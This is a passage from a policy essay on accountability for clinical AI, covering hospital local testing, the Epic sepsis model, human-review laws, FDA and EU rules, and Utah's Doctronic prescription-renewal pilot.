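Staff then test the service locally. They might run it on 5,000 past requests for lisinopril without sending any orders, and have reviewers judge each case from the full record, including results from other clinics. Suppose the service agrees with the reviewers in 4,985 cases, or 99.7 percent, but renews the drug for all six patients who had dangerously high potassium. Despite the high overall score, it has failed every patient for whom the check matters most. The committee could approve the service for other drugs and exclude lisinopril until engineers connect the missing laboratory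 records.

Someone at the hospital also needs to be responsible for the service. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend designating at least one person to lead the use of AI across the organisation, and having policies that identify who monitors the tools. For something as risky as prescribing, it would be safer to name one person for each tool, such as the director of outpatient pharmacy, and give them written authority to stop it without waiting for the next committee meeting.

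Training should cover what the tool doesn't take into account. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), one expert describes a sepsis algorithm that might recommend fluids for a patient with kidney failure, whom the fluids would kill. Staff can learn to watch for a gap like this if it stays the same, but an update may create new ones. Basile Njei of Yale told the magazine that almost everyone would need retraining every six months, and that most organisations don't do this.

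Once the service is running, the owner monitors its error rates and repeats the local test when the vendor changes the model. If a pharmacist finds a renewal that should not have gone out, the report goes into the hospital's existing system for medication errors, and the owner informs the vendor and the hospital's leadership. Joint Commission and CHAI also encourage hospitals to report such events confidentially to an independent body that looks for patterns across hospitals. These reports do not identify the hospital, which makes hospitals more willing to send them. The guidance does not specify whether the reports should name the product, which other hospitals would need to know.

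The guidance is weakest on withdrawal. It mentions managing a tool over its lifecycle but gives no conditions for switching one off. A committee should set these conditions before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the tool. The committee might decide that if the tool renews lisinopril for even one patient with a potassium level above 6, all its lisinopril renewals are suspended that day, and keep enough staff on call to handle the requests.

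In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work. The certificate covers the organisation's procedures and does not validate any AI product, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The first recipient was Hackensack Meridian Health, which runs 18 hospitals in New Jersey. Certification took three weeks, but the organisation had been using its own governance framework for four years, Healthcare Dive reported.

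The assessor used a "tracer", a method borrowed from ordinary hospital inspections. According to Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026), the assessor picked one AI tool, asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor contract, evaluation data and risk rating, and then asked the people using the tool how they used it. One emergency nurse said staff treated its output as another data point, like a white blood cell count. A tracer is a better check than reading policies because it can reveal a tool that staff ignore or follow blindly, but it covers only the tools the assessor picks. The account also comes from the hospital's own chief digital officer and includes no evidence on whether patients did better.

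### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis alarm is the best-known example of why hospitals should test AI locally. Epic's records software included a model that scored each inpatient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They tested it independently on patients whose data had not been used to develop it, covering 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

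The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The researchers chose an alarm threshold within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold, the model missed 67 percent of the stays with sepsis, even though it flagged 18 percent of all stays. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it and that the researchers had not done so. If that is right, every hospital that bought the alarm also took on the technical task of tuning it, and many had nobody to do it. Michigan did have an AI committee, which had already switched off the alarm in April 2020, when fevers from Covid-19 were triggering false alerts.

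In 2022, Epic released a revised model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. In 2024, another Michigan team found that much of the original model's apparent accuracy came from predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, when an alarm is of little use. The case supports holding hospitals accountable, because a hospital found what the vendor's figures had not shown. It also shows how much depends on the individual hospital, since hundreds of others were using the same model.

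### How many hospitals test their AI

The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about their technology each year. ASTP/ONC used the results to calculate how many of the hospitals with predictive AI had tested all or most of their models on their own patients' data:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all hospitals | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy, members of hospital systems | 66% | 76% |
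| Accuracy, independent hospitals | 44% | 41% |
| Bias, all hospitals | 44% | 57% |
| Bias, members of hospital systems | 46% | 62% |
| Bias, independent hospitals | 30% | 31% |

Testing became more common overall, but hardly changed at independent hospitals. The gap in accuracy testing between the two kinds of hospital grew from 22 percentage points to 35. Including hospitals that tested only some or a few of their models raises the 2024 totals to 82 percent for accuracy and 74 percent for bias.

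These figures probably make hospitals look better than they are. Only about half of the invited hospitals took part, and usually one person, often the chief information officer, answered for the whole hospital. The survey had no question about how thorough the tests were, so a hospital that checked 50 records could give the same answer as one that checked 50,000.

Adoption has meanwhile moved faster than testing. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81 percent of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. Seventy-seven percent used generative AI, which writes text such as clinical notes, and 61 percent used generative AI built into the electronic record, up from 32 percent a year earlier. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*,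 found that 28 percent of hospitals that did not consistently test or monitor their predictive models were already using generative AI.

Records are another weak point. A family asking about the lisinopril renewal would need a complete AI audit trail, but *The VIBE-HI framework* cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 22 percent were confident they could produce one within 30 days.

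### Interviews about "agentic" AI

Surveys count tests but show little about how people divide responsibility. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025, for 45 to 60 minutes each. They included developers, people who install AI in clinics, and clinicians who use it. The researchers drew themes from the transcripts instead of testing a hypothesis.

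The interviewees disagreed about what makes AI "agentic". Developers tended to mean a system that breaks a goal into smaller tasks, plans them and uses other software to carry them out. Clinicians and installers tended to mean software that automates a fixed series of steps. One interviewee would not call most current healthcare systems agentic, because they perform only one task. Another, a professor of medicine, called the word "kind of a buzzword".

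Nearly everyone agreed that the systems now in use work under human oversight. One researcher's description of them as "0% autonomous" goes too far, because in 2018 the FDA authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. Doctronic's renewals, which the company plans to automate fully, began a month after the interviews ended.

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that the confusion contributes to an "accountability vacuum". In their account, developers call their products mere tools, the organisations that deploy them point to the vendor's marketing, and clinicians bear the liability whether or not they follow the AI. The claim about deployers needs more evidence, because the study included few hospital administrators and few people from community or rural hospitals.

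Responsibility can be clear even when people disagree over the word "agentic". Without using the term, a hospital can ask on its request form which steps the system completes without approval and who can stop it. The researchers similarly want regulators to make vendors disclose how much autonomy a system is designed to have, alongside what they promise in their marketing.

One interviewee repeatedly asked a group of AI agents which clinical trials the same patient could join, and they sometimes listed four and sometimes none. A hospital committee that ran each case only once in a local test would miss this inconsistency.

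### Small hospitals

Much of this process requires staff that many hospitals lack. Palmieri and colleagues note that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and they expect that a small hospital will buy a standard product and trust the vendor's assurances. Fully developed governance is rare even among larger organisations. In a survey of health systems covered by Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*, only 18 percent said they had it, and most of those had annual patient revenue above $1 billion.

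Hiring more staff would not entirely solve the problem, because small hospitals also have few patients. Suppose a hospital treats 40 cases of sepsis a year and its alarm catches 26 of them. The alarm's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to nearly 80 percent, so the hospital could not tell a poor alarm from a good one.

One reply is to expect less of small hospitals. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* proposes five levels of governance, the lowest suited to small practices and the highest to leading academic systems. Lower expectations make sense for paperwork, but a bad renewal is just as dangerous at a small hospital as at a large one. Palmieri and colleagues suggest that courts may also excuse a hospital that lacked the resources to comply. That would leave its patients with less protection.

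A better answer is for hospitals to share the work of evaluating AI products. Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of hospitals should each evaluate the same products when one authoritative body could do much of the work once. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories to do these evaluations. The Biden administration supported the idea, but the Trump administration opposes it, and critics worry that CHAI, which has many industry members, could entrench the dominant vendors.

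Shared testing would greatly reduce each hospital's work but not eliminate it. A central laboratory can measure how often a model errs, but it cannot check whether a particular hospital has connected its own laboratory records to the model. A pharmacist could check that in an afternoon using ten invented patients. If a small hospital cannot do even this check for a high-risk tool, it has good reason not to use the tool, or to run it through a larger hospital that can do the check.

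### Vendor contracts

Even a well-staffed hospital depends on what the vendor agrees to. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend using contract negotiations to discuss who will monitor a tool, but vendors can use the same negotiations to shift risk to the hospital. Software suppliers often cap their liability at roughly the fees they have received. If a hospital has paid $100,000 for the renewal service and loses a $2 million lawsuit because of a fault in it, such a cap could leave the hospital paying most of the $2 million.

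The vendor's contract does not bind the patient, who never signed it, and the hospital could have refused to buy on those terms. These are reasons to hold the hospital accountable even for a fault that the vendor created and the hospital could not have found, although doing so can seem unfair. The argument is more convincing for large organisations. The contract the assessor examined at Hackensack Meridian was long and heavily negotiated, whereas a 40-bed hospital usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms.

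For safety, contract terms on information matter more than those on money. A hospital needs the vendor's test results, notice before each update, access to the logs, and the right to stop using the tool without a penalty. A legislature could require these terms in every contract, so that small hospitals would not have to bargain for them. Federal policy has been moving the other way. In December 2025, according to *The VIBE-HI framework*, officials proposed dropping a requirement for AI "model cards" from the certification rules for health records software. These cards summarise how a model works and how its makers tested it.

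### Committees and blame

When a hospital gives the job to a committee, responsibility can become so widely shared that nobody feels it. In 2024, 74 percent of hospitals with predictive AI reported in the ASTP/ONC survey that more than one party was accountable for evaluating it, and 38 percent named four or five. Cheney describes three groups at the hospital system Providence, led by the chief data officer, the chief information security officer and the chief ethicist. With a structure like that, one group could approve the renewal service's accuracy, a second its encryption and a third its notice to patients, each assuming that someone else had checked the laboratory data.

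Several groups can still check a tool effectively. ASTP/ONC compares the arrangement to banking, where the staff who use a financial model, a risk management team and internal auditors all examine it. This works because each group has a separate task. A hospital can do the same if it writes down who checks what and requires the tool's owner to sign the final approval.

Under *Darling*, a patient can also sue the hospital for its own failure to supervise, without proving which manager should have acted, which limits how far the hospital can avoid liability by pointing to its committees. It is harder to make an institution responsible for explaining the decision, because the family needs to talk to someone who knows what happened. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) tells patients that they can ask their care team how AI may support their care. But only 27 percent of clinicians say they know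 how their organisation governs AI, according to a Wolters Kluwer report cited by Healthcare Dive. In most hospitals, the tool's owner would be a better person to meet the family.

Hospitals also face few consequences for governing AI badly until a patient sues. The Joint Commission's strongest sanction is to withhold accreditation, which hospitals need to bill insurers. Palmieri and colleagues observed that the Commission had not made the AI guidance a condition of accreditation, and the certification it launched later is voluntary. If accreditation depended on a local test and a named owner for every high-risk tool, executives would have a financial reason to provide both before any patient was harmed.

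## Where the law puts the final decision

Hospitals can decide how closely to supervise most of the AI they use, but the law requires a person to be involved in some decisions. These rules differ in what that person must do, and several would allow little more than a glance at a screen. Utah has suspended some of its own rules so that a few companies can test AI that makes the decision itself.

### What states reserve for people

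The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) counted more than 250 state bills on AI in health care by August of that year, only a small fraction of which had become law. The pace rose slightly in 2026, when Manatt Health counted more than 280 bills, 33 of which were law by the end of July. Many of these laws only require disclosure to patients, but some reserve a task for a licensed person.

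Texas S.B. 1188, in force since September 2025, allows a practitioner to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or a course of treatment if they review every record the AI creates according to the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. The practitioner must also tell patients about the AI, stay within the scope of their licence, and break no other law.

The duty to review under S.B. 1188 applies only to records, and does not oblige a physician to look for information the AI never had. If a Texas physician had overseen the lisinopril renewal, the record would have shown a properly conducted interview and no potassium result. The physician could have confirmed that the record was accurate and approved the order, though ordinary malpractice law might still have required more.

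Illinois went further for therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for notes and records, and to draft treatment plans that a professional reviews and approves. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or detect a client's emotions, and it may not hold therapeutic conversations even if a professional reviews them. The law has good reason to treat conversation differently from paperwork, because a harmful reply reaches the client before any supervisor can read it.

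The ban has gaps. It does not apply to physicians, as the American Medical Association points out, so it does not bind psychiatrists. It is also aimed at services that companies offer as therapy, but many people describe their troubles to a general-purpose chatbot. Nevada passed a similar ban in 2025. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires suppliers to disclose that the user is talking to a machine, and it restricts advertising.

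Other laws allow only a person to deny insurance coverage. Under California's S.B. 1120, in force since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. An insurer can use AI to help assess the request, but the AI must use the patient's own history, not just group data.

State rules of this kind require different amounts of human review. Nebraska forbids insurers to make an algorithm the "sole basis" of a denial, which an insurer could arguably satisfy by having a doctor confirm each one. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review every denial individually and exercise independent judgement. In Texas, a separate law, S.B. 815, bars automated systems from making a denial even "partly". Pierce explains in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*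 that a qualified human reviewer must make the denial and that the state's insurance department can audit the algorithms.

The weaker wording matters because a doctor can approve a denial with almost no effort. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna, using an automated system, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

California's rule applies only to decisions that go against the patient, so an insurer may let software approve requests by itself. That makes sense for insurance, where a wrong denial can leave a patient untreated and a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money. With prescriptions, approval can be the dangerous decision. The lisinopril patient would have been safer if the system had refused. A legislature that copied the insurance rule for prescribing would require a doctor to decide every refusal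 but let the system approve a fatal renewal by itself.

The AMA wants a broader rule. According to Pierce, its delegates adopted policies in the summer of 2026 requiring AI tools for diagnosis, prescribing and care management to work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician". The requirement is hard to reconcile with a service like Doctronic's, since the doctor who first prescribed the drug may not know that an AI is renewing it. It also fits awkwardly with the AMA's October framework, which accepts that AI agents may take over some clinical functions once evidence supports them.

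### The exemption for software a clinician can check

Federal law does not generally require a person to make the final decision, but it gives developers a reason to include one. Software that diagnoses disease or recommends treatment is normally a medical device, and its developer may need the FDA's authorisation before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted software that meets four conditions:

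1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

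A company could probably claim the exemption for a tool that interviews patients who want lisinopril, compares their answers with a guideline and shows a physician its recommendation and the reasons for it. If the company let the tool send orders straight to the pharmacy, no professional would review them and the exemption would no longer apply. The company would then face the cost and delay of federal review, even if the code were identical.

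It is sensible in principle to have either a clinician check each recommendation or the FDA check the product, and the agency has authorised products that work without a clinician, such as the system for diabetic eye disease. But the exemption depends on what the developer intends. A tool can qualify because a physician could review its reasoning, even if the physicians who use it have ten seconds per patient and never do. The developer then avoids federal review, and the physician answers for a decision that nobody has properly checked. Researchers have run experiments to test whether even attentive reviewers catch errors.

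The FDA has tried to make the fourth condition more concrete. Its 2022 guidance recommended that software show the clinician any missing or unexpected data. A screen that read "no potassium result available" might have prompted the physician to ask for one. The agency also said that software for urgent decisions fails the condition because clinicians have no time to review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026 it relaxed one part of its approach, announcing that it would not enforce device rules against some software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

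Clinicians will soon have less information for such a review. The federal requirement for AI model cards in certified health record systems ends on December 28, 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Clinicians will still be able to see a recommendation and the patient data behind it, but they may not know whether the tool works well for patients like theirs.

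### Europe and the NHS

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's approval before sale. Developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence
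- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. A service that renewed lisinopril automatically might comply if a trained pharmacist monitored it and could stop it. In the lisinopril case, that pharmacist might have noticed a pattern of renewals without blood tests and prevented later harm, but would probably not have caught the first such renewal. Article 14 is therefore closer to a rule for supervising autonomous systems than a guarantee that a professional will make the final decision.

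Article 14 does not bind anyone yet, either. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, The National Law Review reported that month. The duties will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028, a year later than before. For uses that the Act lists separately, which include emergency patient triage, the date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly.

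Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, but a solely automated decision that uses health data needs either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A patient who consents can usually still demand that a person intervene, and can contest the result.

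A company cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a person who approves everything. European regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, an AI recommendation that physicians almost always follow might count as the decision. No comparable ruling has settled the point for medicine, and a court might give more weight to a doctor's independent professional duties than to a bank clerk's.

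In England, the National Health Service's position is that AI supports clinical decisions and a health professional makes the final one. This is guidance, and the NHS already allows some exceptions. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, conditionally recommended DERM, an AI system that assesses images of suspicious skin lesions. Some hospitals have used it to discharge patients with harmless lesions without a dermatologist looking at the images. British data protection law has also loosened its general limits on automated decisions, although strict conditions remain for those that use health data. These rules apply only to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", so whether they apply also depends on what a reviewer actually does.

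### How Utah suspended its rules

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it set state rules aside temporarily to test new uses of AI. The agency that regulates the activity must also sign. For Doctronic, that was the Division of Professional Licensing, which made the trial possible by promising not to act against the company or the named physician.

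The agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also relaxes the rules for telehealth. A telehealth provider in Utah normally has to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, but Doctronic's AI does not. The company promised in its proposal to log every decision point for review, so the information should exist, and patients may still be able to get it under privacy law, which the agreement does not waive. Still, a state that wants to learn from mistakes had little reason to weaken patients' access to their records.

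The waiver leaves patients free to sue. Doctronic must also protect the state against claims arising from its work. Either side can end the agreement at any time. The initial term ran from October 2025 to October 2026, and the Office can grant up to two 12-month extensions. On December 1, Nonalgorithmic described the trial as still running under such an agreement.

Doctronic's original list contained 192 drugs, including contraceptives, blood thinners, and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. The list excludes controlled substances. The state later removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can cause dangerous rhythms, and a headache remedy containing the barbiturate butalbital. The list still includes spironolactone, which, like lisinopril, can raise potassium. Patients who take both are at greater risk, and doctors ordinarily monitor them with blood tests.

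The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that before companies enrol a patient, they must either insure themselves or carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI. Self-insurance is only a promise to pay claims from the company's own funds, which is of little use to a patient if a start-up runs out of money. The agreement Doctronic signed, however, has no insurance clause and requires only that the company have the financial resources to use the technology responsibly. Doctronic says it carries malpractice insurance.

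### What the first results show

In the agreement's three phases, the physician first approves each renewal, then checks all of them afterwards, and finally checks only a sample. In November 2026, Doctronic was still in the first phase, with a practitioner authorising every renewal. To advance, it needs the required number of filled prescriptions and the Office's approval.

The agreement's benchmarks are how often the AI approves a request, how often physicians agree and whether the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Later phases add how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician, how satisfied patients are and how quickly they get a renewal. The agreement sets no minimum for any of these. Doctronic must report harm it becomes aware of, but the benchmarks do not include hospital admissions or blood results after a renewal. They could all look good while patients on lisinopril were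 developing high potassium.

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI passed the other 28 percent of cases to a physician, TechTarget reported. So in about 6 or 7 of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed a prescription and the reviewing physician disagreed.

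A disagreement is not necessarily a dangerous error. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted in its spring update that the company, in its analyses, rated none of the reported cases above "minor-to-moderate risk". *Healthcare AI*, an undated State of Utah slide deck for the licensing board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other and that the system tended to be overcautious. If doctors disagree with each other about one renewal in ten, 91 percent may be close to the highest score any system could reach.

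However, these results are weak evidence of whether the AI can work alone. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. Agreement is also a poor test for missing information, because a physician who sees only what the AI saw will approve the lisinopril renewal too, and the case will count as a success. To catch the error, reviewers would need the patient's full record, which a careful hospital would use in its local test.

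The update also mentioned that outside testers had found weaknesses when they tried to mislead the system. Officials judged that its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. They did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because they had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

Utah set a much stricter standard for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. Physicians must agree with its AI in more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91 percent would be well below that, if the two companies measure agreement in the same way. A strict numerical threshold is easier to enforce than a general promise of "consistent safety". But if psychiatrists agree with each other less than 98 percent of the time, a company could meet the threshold only by choosing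 easy cases or lenient reviewers.

### The licensing board's objection

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Board, a licensing body, called on the state to suspend the Doctronic trial immediately, pending further discussion. They said every refill needs clinical judgement. They also objected that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and they wanted people with medical training to review all such proposals beforehand.

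The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the Office and the licensing division replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. A physician was approving every renewal, so they considered the trial to already meet the standard of care. They also noted that the board is advisory, and objected that its members should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting.

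Their reply was reasonable about the danger in April, because physicians still approved each order. But it did not answer the board's main objection, which was to AI renewing prescriptions without a doctor's judgement. Under the plan, that would begin in the second phase, when a physician sees a renewal only after it has gone out. If the first phase is safe because a physician approves everything, its safety record cannot justify removing that approval. The state would need evidence about the AI's own decisions, so the quality of the agreement figures is very important.

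The board did gain some influence through a working group on AI, which now meets regularly with the Office and comments on proposals before approval. The slides for the board list changes to the Doctronic trial, including outside validation of its data, better use of health records and clearer terms on liability. They also include a request for help with about 40 new proposals. The board's members are volunteers with full-time jobs, and they will struggle to examine that many in depth.

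### From renewals to first prescriptions

By October 2026, Utah had authorised five clinical AI trials:

| Company | What the AI may do | Human review at the start | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew drugs for long-term conditions | A physician approves each renewal | First phase |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric drugs | A physician approves each renewal | Authorised; the state's FAQ gives no current phase |
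| August AI | Renew routine prescriptions | A physician approves each renewal | Not begun in early October |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose acne and issue first prescriptions for creams and gels | A physician approves each prescription | First stage |
| Expect Fitness | Design pelvic floor exercise and care plans for women | The available summaries of the trial do not specify it | Not begun in early October |

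All three trials Utah announced that month could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two of the state's large hospital systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on to the experiment.

Nolla's trial goes further than Doctronic's because the AI makes the diagnosis and writes the first prescription. When an AI renews lisinopril, a clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug. The risks are smaller in other ways, because Nolla treats only adults, does not cover severe acne and offers no oral drugs. Its system can only choose from approved options, based on photographs of the face and the patient's answers.

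*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a trial in which a physician first approves each prescription for up to 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample until the trial ends on October 5, 2027. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations in earlier cases. At 96 percent, about 20 of the 500 patients in the second stage would receive a treatment that a reviewing clinician would not have chosen. A day's delay in correcting that is usually tolerable for a mild cream, but may not be for a drug that can stop the heart.

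Utah authorised this trial before Doctronic had completed any phase. The timing is defensible because autonomy is safer to test with acne creams than with blood-pressure drugs, but the state was not following its own idea of moving from simpler tasks to harder ones as evidence supported it.

### Is the software a medical device?

Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's trial leaves several federal questions open. One is whether the system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission before the trial began and received it. Another is whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe at all or reserves that for licensed people.

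On the first question, Nolla's position looks weaker than Doctronic's. The FDA's guidance treats a photograph taken for a medical purpose as a medical image, and software that analyses medical images falls outside the exemption even when a physician reviews every result. Doctronic's system works mainly from text, so it has a better claim to the exemption while physicians approve each renewal, but it would lose that claim in the second phase. Both companies could still argue that they are practising medicine, but no court has accepted that argument for prescribing software.

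Federal law also allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer them. That may explain why Utah requires every order to be sent under a physician's name and licence, including orders the physician has never seen. The name satisfies a formal requirement, but a court could rule that a prescription requires the licence holder to actually make the decision.

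The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, which lowers the immediate risk for the companies but leaves these questions open. Congress might settle some of them. According to Nonalgorithmic, Senator Bill Cassidy has published a draft bill under which Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, would test paying for AI that performs a clinical function by itself.

### What would count as review

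On November 24, 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Representative Dave Shallenberger posted draft legislation for the 2027 session. Most of these laws require review without defining it, a problem the draft addresses. The Office describes the text as "not set in stone".

Under the draft, as Nonalgorithmic summarises it, a review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and can change or reject it. Five practices do not count:

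- checking only a sample of outputs
- checking an output after it has reached the patient
- confirming only that the system ran or that someone completed a form
- letting an output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- giving the clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge each one

By this definition, the later phases of Doctronic's trial involve no meaningful review. Even the first phase might not meet it, because a physician who approves lisinopril without being able to see a recent potassium result arguably has too little information, however carefully they read the screen. The definition is a much better rule than the Texas duty to review records, because it would require the company to obtain the missing result or let the physician ask for it.

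AI that acts before a clinician's review, or without one, could operate only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's. These agreements last at most three years, including extensions, so a company with a successful trial would eventually need a new law to continue. The draft would also require hospitals to keep a written record for every AI tool of which version is running, which patients it serves, who must review its output and who hears about failures. The state would enforce this through the hospital's licence. Hospitals could not make using a tool a condition of employment.

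Meaningful review takes time, and Nonalgorithmic raises the question of who will do it. At three minutes each, 50,000 renewals a year would take 2,500 hours, somewhat more than one full-time physician works. If finding a missing blood result raised the average to ten minutes, the total would be more than 8,000 hours, enough to require at least four physicians. A large hospital system could afford to hire them, but not a rural clinic that turned to AI because it could not recruit one doctor.

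## The argument for leaving the final decision with a licensed professional

Properly reviewing 50,000 renewals a year could occupy several physicians full time, so defenders of such review need to explain what patients gain from it. The most prominent defender is the AMA, whose delegates adopted policies in June 2026 that treat AI as an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker". The AMA's August framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), lists five responsibilities that physicians should keep however the technology changes: preserving patients' trust, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the use of technology, and maintaining the profession's expertise.

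The AMA does not set out a formal argument, but its documents and those of other defenders suggest one with five premises:

1. A licensed professional has to answer questions about a decision, and can face discipline or lose the right to practise.
2. A professional owes loyalty to the individual patient.
3. A professional can weigh wishes and circumstances that are missing from the record.
4. A professional can notice when a case falls outside what the system was built for.
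5. A professional gives the patient a person to trust and to name.

The conclusion is that a licensed professional should make the final decision. Each premise could be true without the others. Some also support the weaker conclusion that a professional should answer for the AI's decisions, even without making each one.

### Someone to discipline

The AMA maintains that an AI system cannot hold a physician's licence. In a press release, it accepts that AI can augment physicians but asks people not to call it a doctor. The reason for both positions is that a licence deters doctors, who, unlike an AI system, have a livelihood to lose.

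The threat of discipline improves only what the doctor can influence. It gives a physician who can request a missing potassium result a reason to do so, but a physician who can only press "approve" or "reject" on a crowded screen will worry more without learning more about the patient.

Medicine also has professionals who answer for results they never see. In many hospital laboratories, software automatically releases routine blood results that fall within set limits, and a laboratory director is responsible for those limits and the quality of the testing. A defender of case-by-case review can reply that a blood result is only information, which a clinician usually considers before treating anyone. An automatic renewal takes effect without that later check. This difference is a reason to want a safeguard before treatment, but a medical director who controls the renewal service and answers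 for its rules could meet the need for someone to discipline.

### Loyalty to one patient

In the AMA's June announcement, chief executive John Whyte said patients deserve decisions "guided by a physician who understands their individual needs". At the same meeting, the AMA adopted a policy against corporate control of medical practices. An AMA trustee said the policy was meant to keep medical decisions with physicians "rather than corporate interests", according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*.

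Conflicts of interest are a greater worry with AI because whoever controls a system can shift thousands of decisions at once. Suppose a company that renews prescriptions also owns a pharmacy. Two blood-pressure drugs suit most of its patients equally well, and the company instructs the AI to suggest switching to the more profitable one. The suggestions would pass an accuracy test because every patient gets an acceptable drug, but many patients would pay more than they need to. A physician whose duty is to the patient would have grounds to object.

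Doctors have divided loyalties too. Some earn more when they provide more care, and many work for companies that can dismiss them. Doctronic's own physicians review its renewals, and the Cigna doctors who spent about a second on each claim they rejected were also licensed. A licence therefore creates a duty of loyalty but does not ensure that the doctor is free to act on it.

For insurance decisions, the AMA's June policy asks insurers to have a doctor sign off and to disclose the clinical logic, data and guidelines behind a denial. Disclosure may protect patients better than review by the insurer's doctor, because it allows the patient's own doctor to challenge the decision.

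### Wishes and circumstances outside the record

In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) describe a system that uses a diabetic patient's electronic record to recommend starting insulin. The clinician talks to the patient and may decide against insulin. The group includes the three researchers who wrote about AI Clinician, the sepsis system.

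Suppose the patient is 82, and her record doesn't mention that she lives alone, sees poorly and would rather accept a higher risk of complications in ten years than inject herself every day. Insulin would lower her blood sugar, but if she misread a dose, she could fall unconscious with nobody there to help.

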